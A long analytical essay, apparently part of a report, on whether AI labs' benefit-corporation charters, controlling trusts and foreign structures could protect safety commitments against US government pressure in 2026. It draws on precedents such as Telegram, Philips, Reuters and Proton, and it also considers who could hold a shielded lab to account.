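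Durov had several advantages that a lab's leaders would lack. He has said that Telegram employs only a few dozen people, few enough to move to another city on one plane. They can run the service on ordinary servers in any country that admits them. A frontier lab has thousands of employees, many with families and property in the United States, and its data centres take years to build. If it moved its headquarters to Switzerland, American officials could stop many more people at airports than they could with Telegram, and they could still act against the data centres in Indiana or Texas without arresting anyone.

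The US government can't jail people merely for keeping a safety commitment. Refusing a contract clause, as Amodei did, is not a crime, but it is a crime to wilfully defy a valid export order or a priority order under the Defense Production Act. A judge can also jail someone for contempt, as courts have done to people who put money into foreign trusts and then said they couldn't get it back.

A lab could try to make its executives less useful to arrest by requiring people in several countries to approve any change to a safeguard. Durov owned Telegram, so he couldn't plausibly say that he lacked the power to change its policy, but an executive with one vote of five could honestly say that. This might persuade a fair judge to release the executive, as the Brazilian judge released Dzodan. It would help less with officials who expected the other four to give in to get their colleague home.

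## Can a benefit corporation's charter refuse a government demand?

An executive facing arrest might want to say that the company's charter forbids what officials are demanding. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so how much that would help depends first on what Delaware law lets a charter do.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be a good effect on people other than stockholders or a reduction in a bad one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That wording doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, so one director could sincerely believe that it rules out autonomous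 killing while another believes that humanity is safer when democracies have the best weapons.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute assigns no weights to these. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that Delaware's courts have given no guidance either, so a board could give profit a third of the weight or only a fifth. A decision meets this duty if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Even directors who fail that test normally pay no damages if they had no conflict of interest and the charter contains a standard protective clause.

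This leniency helps directors who give in to a demand as much as those who refuse it. If Anthropic's board had accepted the Pentagon's clause to save several billion dollars in revenue, it could also have defended that decision as a reasonable balance.

The people who are meant to benefit can't enforce any of this. Directors owe them no duty under section 365, so an American whom the government monitored using Claude could not sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting humanity. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 2 percent was worth $7.6 billion. The November listing cut the threshold to $2 million, which a small fund could afford.

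Stockholders also get a report at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. The board picks the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and it can keep the report from the public unless the charter or bylaws require publication.

### How a company drops the status

Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the approval of two-thirds of its stock to stop being a benefit corporation. The legislature removed that rule, and a company can now give up the status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and a majority of the voting stock approves, unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, the founders' company has 50.1 percent of the general vote and might be able to approve such an amendment alone, but the board, a majority of which is elected by the trust, would have to propose it first.

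A company can drop its benefit corporation status with little public notice, as the AI company xAI did, though under Nevada law. Elon Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation that was supposed to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", as The Decoder reported. Nevada required it to assess its impact every year against a third-party standard and publish the result. State records show that xAI ended the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had it.

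xAI was an easy case, because Musk controlled it and it had no public stockholders to persuade. But it does show that the status lasts only as long as the people with the votes want it, and that outsiders may not notice when it goes.

### Turning down business and disobeying an order

When a government offers a contract or threatens to take its business elsewhere, a benefit charter protects directors from stockholders who might otherwise sue them for saying no and giving up the money.

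Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can also turn down a customer, because courts rarely second-guess a decision that could plausibly help the business in the long run. Fried and Reiter note that their managers can get away with giving up profit if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. A benefit charter lets managers give up more profit and do so openly. Anthropic's refusal was public and put billions of dollars at risk, so the extra protection had some value.

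A benefit corporation's charter would protect an AI lab more against a takeover than against a government demand. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, they must seek the best price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. A government could encourage a friendly buyer to bid for an AI lab, much as Kremlin-friendly companies took over VKontakte. A benefit corporation's directors could reject that bid because they expected the buyer to drop the lab's safety commitments.

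A charter can't authorize a company to refuse a valid federal order, because the charter gets its force from state law, which such an order overrides. Delaware also allows people to form corporations only for lawful purposes, and the clause that spares directors from paying damages doesn't cover knowing violations of the law. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, stockholders accused the company's directors of tolerating safety violations to increase profit. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," the judge wrote. A director who defied a valid export order would have the same problem, even if the goal was to benefit humanity.

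A company's stated purpose helped it resist a federal mandate in one famous case, *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The Supreme Court excused a family-owned chain of craft stores from paying for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance, and mentioned the company's statement of purpose, which committed the owners to running it on Biblical principles. But the exemption came from the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, and the statement was only evidence that the owners' beliefs were sincere. Congress has passed no similar act for beliefs about AI safety.

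Directors who receive an order can still challenge it in court and ask for a stay without disobeying it. They can also choose the most cautious lawful way to comply, as Apple did with its encrypted backups in Britain. A benefit charter would protect them from stockholders who preferred a cheaper way.

The table sorts the US government's 2026 measures and threats against Anthropic.

| Measure | Lost business or order? | What the charter could do |
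|---|---|---|
| Demand that Anthropic accept an all-lawful-uses clause | Lost business: the department set terms for a contract | Protect directors who declined |
| Trump's instruction that agencies stop using Claude | Lost business: it bound the agencies | Protect directors whom stockholders blamed for the loss |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lost business: it was aimed at the contractors | The same |
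| The two supply-chain designations | Lost business: they excluded Anthropic from certain purchases | The same |
| The Pentagon's move of its AI work to other models | Lost business | The same |
| Trump's threat of civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out | Threat of legal action | Nothing, if the action had a valid legal basis |
| Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act | Threat of an order that he never issued | Nothing, if the order was valid |
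| The export letter of June 12 | Order | Nothing. Anthropic obeyed it |

Nearly everything the government did to punish Anthropic's refusal cost the company business, and a benefit charter is useful against that kind of pressure. The export letter was the only binding order in the table that Anthropic itself had to carry out. It restricted who could use two models but didn't require Anthropic to permit surveillance or autonomous weapons. So the events of 2026 didn't test how well a charter would protect a company ordered to break a safety commitment, and the law suggests it would offer very little protection.

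### Would stronger clauses help?

Anthropic's stated benefit is vague, but a lab could write a much more specific one. Delaware lets a charter limit a company's business and the powers of its directors, as long as the limits don't conflict with state law.

Suppose a charter barred the company from ever supplying AI for lethal weapons that choose their own targets. A stockholder could enforce this ban more easily than the duty to balance, because section 367's minimum holding applies only to suits about balancing. Delaware sets no minimum for stockholders' suits in ordinary corporations, according to the legal casebook publisher H2O, so someone with one share might be able to challenge a forbidden sale. However, Delaware law treats a contract that exceeds a company's powers as valid unless a court sets it aside. A Delaware judge would find it very hard to set aside a Pentagon contract, because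 people generally can't sue the federal government without its consent.

Officials could also argue about the wording. If a drone prompts a tired operator to approve a target every two seconds, officials could say that the operator is choosing the targets.

A charter clause banning a particular use would not defeat a valid order under the Defense Production Act, but it might be useful evidence in a dispute over one. A supplier may insist on its regularly established terms unless the Commerce Department overrules it, and a lab whose charter had banned the use for years could more easily show that the ban was one of those terms.

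A charter can also require a supermajority, such as 90 percent of the votes, to amend the prohibition, and Delaware law then requires the same 90 percent to remove that requirement. The clause has to cover mergers too, because Delaware courts have let companies eliminate protected terms by merging into another company when the clause mentioned only amendments. A supermajority clause would have made xAI's exit harder. But a government with a valid order doesn't need the charter amended, and one without an order can keep up the financial pressure until enough stockholders give in. The supermajority would also make it hard for a lab to correct a badly written prohibition.

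**A duty to litigate before complying** would be lawful if it required directors to challenge a demand promptly, but not if it required them to disobey a binding order while they waited for a judge. The June letter took effect immediately, so Anthropic would have had to comply while it sued. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the letter, as Fortune reported, and Commerce withdrew it before the end of the month. A duty to sue first could have harmed those talks. Officials could also avoid triggering the duty by hinting at what they want over the telephone.

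The duty to litigate is weak against informal pressure, and **a duty to publish demands** could work better. Section 366 already lets a charter require the company to publish reports on its public benefit, and a lab could add a requirement to disclose any official request to weaken a safeguard. Officials may not make a request if they expect it to become public. They could avoid disclosure with a gag order or by classifying the contract, so the clause would need an exception for lawful secrecy. Some internet companies have tried to get around gag orders by regularly publishing a statement that they have received no secret demands, then dropping the statement when one arrives. US courts haven't settled whether that is legal.

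### OpenAI's promises to two states

OpenAI's charter already has a stronger clause than Anthropic's, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control over the business. Former employees and charities petitioned both attorneys general to stop it. The plan that went ahead in October 2025 turned the business into a benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge.

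The Foundation owns only 26 percent of OpenAI Group but appoints every director and can remove any of them. Other stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in a year if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's promises to the state. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not profit. The Foundation must approve any change to that mission and any sale of the company's main assets. It keeps these powers while it holds a special class of stock, which its board may decide to give up.

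The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see. At the start, every other Foundation director also sat on the company's board. In November 2023, the non-profit's directors fired Sam Altman, though they had to take him back within days. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen overlooked this when he called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

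OpenAI has promised to keep the headquarters of both the Foundation and the company in California, but the promise is subject to the Foundation's mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided that the mission required a move to Texas or Switzerland, the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting. It must give the same notice of a change of control or a change to OpenAI Group's mission. The memorandum doesn't give California a veto, but three weeks is long enough for the state's lawyers to prepare a lawsuit.

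Delaware obtained similar promises. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Benefit-corporation law doesn't let the public sue OpenAI Group's directors for neglecting the mission, but an attorney general can act on the public's behalf against the Foundation that appoints them. If the federal government pressed OpenAI to drop a safety commitment and the directors gave in too easily, Jennings or her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, could ask a court to intervene. They could not cancel a valid federal order, and Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general would always have the will, means or political clout to act.

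The same powers give the two states a way to put pressure on OpenAI. A charity regulator's job is to protect the charity's purpose, but California's memorandum also records that OpenAI will hire more people in the state, expand its offices there and generate tax revenue, none of which makes a model safer. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the Foundation must pay for any outside experts he hires to review a major change. A future attorney general could use those meetings to make more harmful requests. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" is broad enough for an official to argue that it requires OpenAI to help the police, or forbids it to help the army.

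Having a charity at the top gives the federal government another legal link to the company, because the Foundation is exempt from federal tax and the Internal Revenue Service can revoke that exemption. In 2025 President Trump said he would take away Harvard's exemption, although federal law bars a president from asking the agency to investigate a particular taxpayer.

### Did structure decide how the two companies answered the Pentagon?

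Anthropic refused the all-lawful-uses clause in February 2026, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. The companies' stated positions were closer than this suggests. Altman said OpenAI's agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted the standard of all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law to define those limits, while Anthropic wanted prohibitions in the contract that would apply even if the law allowed the use. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, which gives it a technical control that Anthropic lacked.

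In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that legal structure helps to explain the difference. In their view, the 2025 restructuring turned OpenAI into a business that earns money for a charity. The Foundation has announced a $25 billion commitment to health programmes and other causes, so OpenAI can present a defence contract as a way to pay for good works. Anthropic's controlling trust has no claim on the company's profits, so it is harder for Anthropic to defend a doubtful contract that way.

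That account of the incentives is reasonable, but judging by the charters alone, OpenAI would have been more likely than Anthropic to refuse. OpenAI Group's directors must ignore profit on safety issues, while Anthropic's only have to weigh safety against profit. OpenAI's directors may not have seen the contract as a safety issue, and if the safety committee objected, it did not stop the deal.

The timing doesn't fit well either. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024 and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Both happened before the restructuring, when its investors' profits were still capped and the non-profit existed mainly to govern the business. Google, an ordinary corporation with no public benefit in its charter, also agreed to all lawful uses. Three companies are too few to prove much, but OpenAI behaved more like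 Google than like Anthropic, whose legal form is much closer to OpenAI's.

The people in charge are a simpler explanation for Anthropic's refusal. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly over disagreements about safety, and he defended the two prohibitions with arguments about what Claude could safely do. Anthropic's structure did not oblige him to hold out, but it probably made doing so easier, since stockholders had little chance of suing successfully over the lost revenue.

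Anthropic's other decisions that month support this reading. On February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was relaxing its safety policy. Anthropic had previously paused work on models it might classify as dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Its directors could defend this change under the same balancing duty that protected their refusal of the Pentagon's demand.

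## Can a trust hold the commitments beyond the government's reach?

A benefit charter lets Anthropic's directors turn down a contract, but whether they want to depends largely on who chooses them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of them, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. A board chosen this way might hold out longer against a government that threatened the company's revenue. But officials could pressure the trustees, or give their orders to someone the trustees don't control.

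### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's outside counsel, and they describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines profit with its mission. At first the trust could elect only one of five directors. Its share of the board grew over time, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates its right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026, the month of the Pentagon's ultimatum.

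Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in its October 2026 prospectus, which describes five classes of stock. The table draws on the prospectus and on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
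| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

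The founders needed the Class F share because they own so little of the company. Dario Amodei had about 2 percent in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of the Class A stockholders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

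The trust and the founders therefore elect separate groups of directors, but the trust does not have full control over one of its four seats. The board's nominating committee can object to the trust's choice for that seat, or to the trust's removal of that director without cause, and employees then vote on the decision, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Without that seat, the trust would have three of the seven directors, so its majority can depend on an employee vote.

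Four people currently serve as trustees, and a fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026. Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

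Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees now choose their colleagues and successors for renewable one-year terms, but must consult the company first. The law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The arrangement also depends on whom they choose to succeed them.

### Who can override the trust

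The trust has had an investor override from the beginning. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers saw this as a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly, and they made the required majority grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

They didn't give the numbers, which bothered critics. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, concluded that the Class T stock would last until the trust gave it up, and that the company could not remove the stock's powers before then. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found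 no override in the charter in force just before the listing and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public then. On that reading, stockholders can't abolish the Class T stock, but they can change or dissolve the trust that holds it.

The Financial Times has reported the threshold as 85 percent of the voting power. If that means the general vote, neither the founders nor the other stockholders can reach it alone. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of that vote, so they would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or about 70 percent of that class, including the Class A shares they own.

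Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees' Class E shares carry no general votes, so they could not count toward 85 percent of that vote, and the employees would have to approve the override separately. If Mowshowitz is right, the override is easier to use than the 85 percent figure suggests, because founders usually have more influence over their own staff than over pension funds.

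On either account, nobody can override the trust without the founders while the Class F share exists. This gives the trust some protection from the federal government. Amazon and Google, which together owned 28 percent of Anthropic's stock after the offering, are large government contractors that officials could easily pressure. But pressing them to vote against the trust would almost always fail, because their shares carry no general voting rights. They can still pressure Anthropic as suppliers, since their contracts determine when it gets computing power and financing.

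The protection will weaken once the founders leave and their special share disappears. Class A stockholders will then have the whole general vote, and enough of them might agree to end the trust if a dispute with the government were destroying the value of their shares. Fried and Reiter have criticised mission guardians, which are bodies that can override investors for the sake of a company's mission (Fortune, 2026). They nevertheless count the stockholders' power to override the trust in Anthropic's favour.

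### What the trustees could do in a dispute with Washington

The trust does not hold the model weights, employ the engineers or sign contracts with the Pentagon. The prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. Both descriptions could be true if the trustees act through the directors they choose. The company must warn the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives them a chance to ask those directors to intervene.

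If Anthropic's managers had wanted to accept the Pentagon's clause in February, the trustees could have threatened to replace directors who agreed to it, and a new board could have dismissed the managers. But the trustees would have had only three days to learn of the plan, agree among themselves and find replacements. They can request information from the company, but the company may withhold some to protect customers' confidentiality, and a military customer has more confidential information than most. If instead the managers had wanted to refuse and the directors had wavered, the trustees could at least have promised not to punish the directors for the lost revenue.

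The trust was also not using its full power at the time. Its directors filled at most three of its four seats in February, because Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined only in April. Jay Kreps, another trust director, left in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. With three directors from the trust and three others, the board could split evenly, and the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. He could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors with the support of the other two directors from outside the trust.

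There is no public evidence that the trust played any part in the 2026 dispute. Amodei conducted the talks and announced the refusal himself, and two of the four current trustees had not yet joined. The trustees at the time may have advised him privately, or the directors may have been more willing to back him because investors could not replace most of them. But Amodei wanted to refuse anyway, so the dispute did not test whether the trust could stop a chief executive who wanted to give in.

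**Officials could also pressure the trustees.** Only four people now serve, so three make a majority, and all four have careers in the United States. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security, and the government can end that kind of access. He also works at Harvard, which has been in a dispute with the Trump administration. Bernanke has less to lose from displeasing officials. Trustees who know Washington might help Anthropic negotiate, but people who value their standing there may find it harder to resist pressure.

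Against a valid order, the trustees could do no more than choose directors who would challenge it in court.

### Trustees abroad and duress clauses

A lab might try to protect its trustees by choosing people in, say, Zurich and adding a duress clause, which is common in offshore trusts that protect wealthy people from creditors. If a court or government orders someone to use a power under the trust, that person loses the power, and it usually passes to a trustee in another country. The person can then truthfully tell the judge that they are unable to comply.

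An American couple, Denyse and Michael Anderson, tested this defence in *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999). They had helped to run a telemarketing scheme that promised investors returns of 50 percent within a few months, and put their profits in a trust in the Cook Islands. They and a local company were the trustees. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued them, and a judge ordered them to bring the money back. The Andersons faxed the company to ask for it. The company replied that the judge's order was an event of duress, removed the Andersons as trustees and kept the money where it was.

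The judge held the couple in contempt and jailed them for about six months. On appeal, they argued that complying was impossible, which is normally a good defence to contempt. The Ninth Circuit did not believe them. The Andersons were also the trust's protectors, who could replace its trustees and had a say in whether duress had occurred. They had earlier got more than $1 million out of the trust to pay taxes. After the FTC pointed out their powers as protectors, they tried to resign from that role as well, which hurt their credibility.

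The court left open whether people who had truly given up control could use the defence. Another federal appeals court was stricter in *In re Lawrence* (2002), holding that Stephan Jay Lawrence could not rely on an impossibility he had created himself. He had moved about $7 million into an offshore trust shortly before losing a large arbitration case. He spent about seven years in jail before a judge concluded that more time there would not make him pay.

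The clauses did keep the money abroad while the Andersons and Lawrence were in jail. An AI lab's managers might also accept jail if they cared enough about a safety commitment. They would have a better case than the Andersons, because they would not be hiding the profits of a fraud and could set up the trust years before any dispute, with independent trustees whom they had no power to replace. A fair judge might well believe that they couldn't instruct those trustees.

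But the government would rarely need the trustees' cooperation, because its orders would go to managers and engineers in California. A duress clause would stop foreign trustees from obeying an order to elect compliant directors, but the existing directors would already have to comply. The clause also would not help when the government wants the lab to stop doing something. The export letter of June 12 led Anthropic to switch off two models, and a trust that froze everyone's powers could not have switched them back on.

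A duress clause would matter only if people abroad controlled something the work requires, such as part of a split key needed to retrain a model. A judge could still order the lab's own engineers to build a system that works without the key. Requiring the key would also stop the engineers from making an urgent safety fix if the people abroad were slow or unwilling to help.

Drafting the clause would be hard too. If it took effect whenever an American authority gave an order, it would obstruct a fair licensing law or a judge's order to preserve evidence. If it applied only to improper coercion, someone would have to decide which orders were improper coercion, and the Andersons' case suggests that American judges will be suspicious if the lab's own executives decide.

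Foreign trustees would still hold their power through a share in a Delaware company. Delaware law treats shares in its companies as located in Delaware, wherever their owner is, so the state's courts could rule on who owned the Class T share and who could vote it. The federal government could treat foreign trustees' power to elect most of the board as foreign control of an American business. The committee that reviews foreign investment could then examine the arrangement, and the President could block it on national security grounds. Because the trustees would be foreign, he could also use his emergency economic powers to freeze their interest in the share.

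The Pentagon has long used trusts for almost the opposite purpose. If a foreign company owns an American defence contractor, the department may require the owner to hand its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. The owner can still collect the profits but has little say in the business. These arrangements can keep a foreign government's influence out of a contractor because the US government has authority over the factory and the staff and is willing to enforce them. If a lab used foreign trustees to protect its commitments from the US government, that government would oppose the arrangement instead of enforcing it.

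### Philips in 1940

The Dutch electronics company Philips used both a foreign seat and trusts to protect itself from a government that physically controlled its headquarters. Its managers began preparing before Germany invaded the Netherlands. They placed its American interests in a trust run by the Hartford National Bank and Trust Company in Connecticut, and made a similar arrangement for Britain. A Dutch law of April 1940 let companies move their legal seats to other parts of the kingdom. When Germany invaded on May 10, Philips moved its seat to Curaçao, a Dutch island in the Caribbean.

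Several of the company's leaders escaped to Britain and then the United States, including its co-founder, Anton Philips, and his son-in-law Frans Otten, who ran it. From there they managed the parts of the business outside occupied Europe. Foreign subsidiaries, patents and money that the company had placed abroad stayed out of German control. The transfer also helped with the Allies, who froze or seized property under enemy control. They would have seen a company with its seat in Eindhoven as an enemy company once the Germans occupied the city.

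The company's legal seat was in Curaçao throughout the occupation, but the factories in Eindhoven and most of the workers could not move. German administrators took charge and made the plants produce radio valves and other equipment for the German war effort. In December 1942 British aircraft bombed the plants, killing more than a hundred Dutch civilians. Frits Philips, Anton's son, had stayed behind to look after the business, and the Germans imprisoned him for several months in 1943 after a strike.

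Philips would be an encouraging precedent for a lab whose weights, money and staff were already in several countries. The Germans couldn't use the Eindhoven company to take over the American one, because independent trustees held the American company and the US government didn't want to help Germany. An American lab with most of its chips and researchers in the United States would be in the position of the Eindhoven factories, which were within the Germans' reach. Philips also had the support of its home government, which had passed the law that let it move and then went into exile.

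Trustees who are independent enough to resist a government can also resist the company that appointed them. The American trust proved hard to undo and lasted into the 1980s, and North American Philips, the company it controlled, became used to making its own decisions. When Philips launched its V2000 video recorder in 1979, North American Philips declined to sell it and sold recorders in the rival VHS format instead.

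### The Reuters trust

The news agency Reuters set up a trust in 1941 to protect its independence. Its chairman, Sir Roderick Jones, had resigned early that year after his directors learned of an understanding with the British government that he had not fully disclosed. Britain's provincial newspapers, which already owned the agency, then brought in the London papers as equal partners. The owners agreed that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, and that it should preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias.

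In January 2020 Britain's National Archives released papers showing that the government had secretly helped to fund Reuters in the 1960s and 1970s. The Information Research Department, a Foreign Office unit that produced anti-Soviet propaganda, arranged the funding. The money paid for more reporting from the Middle East and Latin America, where the government wanted a stronger British news service. Officials hid the payments by having the BBC pay Reuters more for its news subscription.

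The papers did not show that officials had dictated what Reuters reported. But some officials plainly hoped for goodwill and influence, and the agency's customers could not tell whether the officials got them. When the papers came out, a Reuters spokesman said that the 1969 arrangement did not fit the trust's principles and that the company would not make one like it today.

The trust had no obvious way to prevent this, because its main protection was control over who could own the agency. The British government paid Reuters more for its services through the BBC, without trying to buy the agency or replace its directors. Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness, since its main power is over board seats. A government that wanted a quiet exception to a safety commitment could offer a generous contract, and the trustees might never see the terms. Anthropic's accounts are public now that it is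 listed, so a large contract would be hard to hide completely, but nobody could learn from a revenue figure what the lab had agreed to.

A trust's rules also last only as long as its trustees want to keep them, and Reuters' trustees have set aside a rule they were supposed to guard. After the company listed on the stock market in 1984, its rules barred any stockholder from owning 15 percent or more. A special founders' share let the trustees outvote everyone else to defend the company's principles. In 2008 they waived the limit so that the Thomson family's holding company could own more than half of the merged Thomson Reuters. They had commercial reasons, and the new owner promised to respect the agency's independence.

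### The Proton Foundation

Proton adopted a more recent European version in June 2024. Its founders donated shares to a new non-profit, the Proton Foundation in Geneva, which became the company's main shareholder. Nobody can take over Proton without the foundation's consent, and the foundation has no shareholders who could sell it. The company still operates for profit. The foundation's board includes Andy Yen, Proton's chief executive, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web.

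The foundation has a stronger hold on its company than Anthropic's trust has on Anthropic. The foundation owns a large stake, and Swiss law binds it to its stated purpose. A Swiss public authority supervises foundations and can step in if a board misuses the foundation's assets. The trust's single share gives it no economic interest, and a large enough group of founders and stockholders, or perhaps of founders and employees, can override it. Only Anthropic and certain long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, according to Morley and colleagues.

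An American buyer with close ties to Washington couldn't simply buy Proton and change its privacy policy. A lab could copy this useful protection if its founders were willing to give up control. But Yen, Proton's chief executive, sits on the foundation's board, so he is one of the people supervising the company's management.

The foundation was never meant to exempt Proton from Swiss law, and Proton's email service still complies with thousands of Swiss orders a year. As the largest shareholder, the foundation could support the company's campaign against wider surveillance duties and its decision to put servers abroad, but it couldn't stop the Swiss government from changing the rules. If Proton moved its headquarters abroad, the foundation would still be under Swiss supervision unless it moved too.

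## Who could hold a shielded lab to account?

A Swiss public authority can intervene if the Proton Foundation's board misuses the foundation's assets, while no public body has that kind of power over Anthropic's trust. The absence of such a power suits a lab resisting an overbearing government, but when trustees or directors make bad decisions, someone outside the lab needs to be able to correct them.

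### Whom a lab answers to now

People can hold a lab to account if they can find out what it did and penalize it for misconduct. Today, federal agencies can investigate an American lab and give it orders, and courts can make it pay damages. State attorneys general enforce consumer law, and those of California and Delaware also supervise the charity that controls OpenAI. Stockholders can elect directors or sue them. Customers can leave, and staff can resign or report wrongdoing.

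| Who can hold the lab to account | Foreign domicile | Foreign subsidiary | Benefit charter | Controlling trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home regulators | Weaker if staff and servers leave too | Weaker if the subsidiary holds the models or records | No change | No change |
| Courts | Disputes about directors' duties move abroad | Documents take longer to get | Judges accept almost any balance the directors strike | Few people can sue to enforce the trust |
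| State attorneys general | Delaware can no longer ask a court to revoke the charter | Little change | Little change, unless a charity controls the company | None supervises a private purpose trust |
| Stockholders | Depends on the new country's law | Little change | Harder to sue over lost profit | They cannot replace most directors |
| Customers | They may have to sue abroad | Their contract may be with the subsidiary alone | No change | No change |
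| Staff | Those who move may lose American whistleblower protection | The same | No change | No change in their legal rights |

The charter and the trust mainly limit investors' power over a lab, while the foreign structures mainly limit the power of public authorities. A lab that used all four would have directors whom investors couldn't remove and records that its home regulators couldn't easily reach. Customers and staff would still have some power over it, but neither group represents the public.

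### Guardians who may do too much

Fried and Reiter describe mission guardians as "agents without principals". Guardians choose their own successors and can override investors, so nobody can dismiss them for a mistake. Most critics expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all want the company to grow, and a guardian gains nothing by opposing them.

Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward its managers for making a profit, but it can't reward guardians for benefiting humanity because nobody knows how to measure that. Without rewards or the risk of dismissal, guardians may act rashly, which can hurt investors and set back the guardians' own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think it has happened twice.

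#### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever, a British consumer goods company, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board look after the brand and its social mission, but kept control of finance and operations. Nine of the board's eleven directors chose their own successors. For about 20 years Unilever and the board settled their disagreements in private, and the directors say that in 2008 they talked Unilever out of closing a plant in Vermont.

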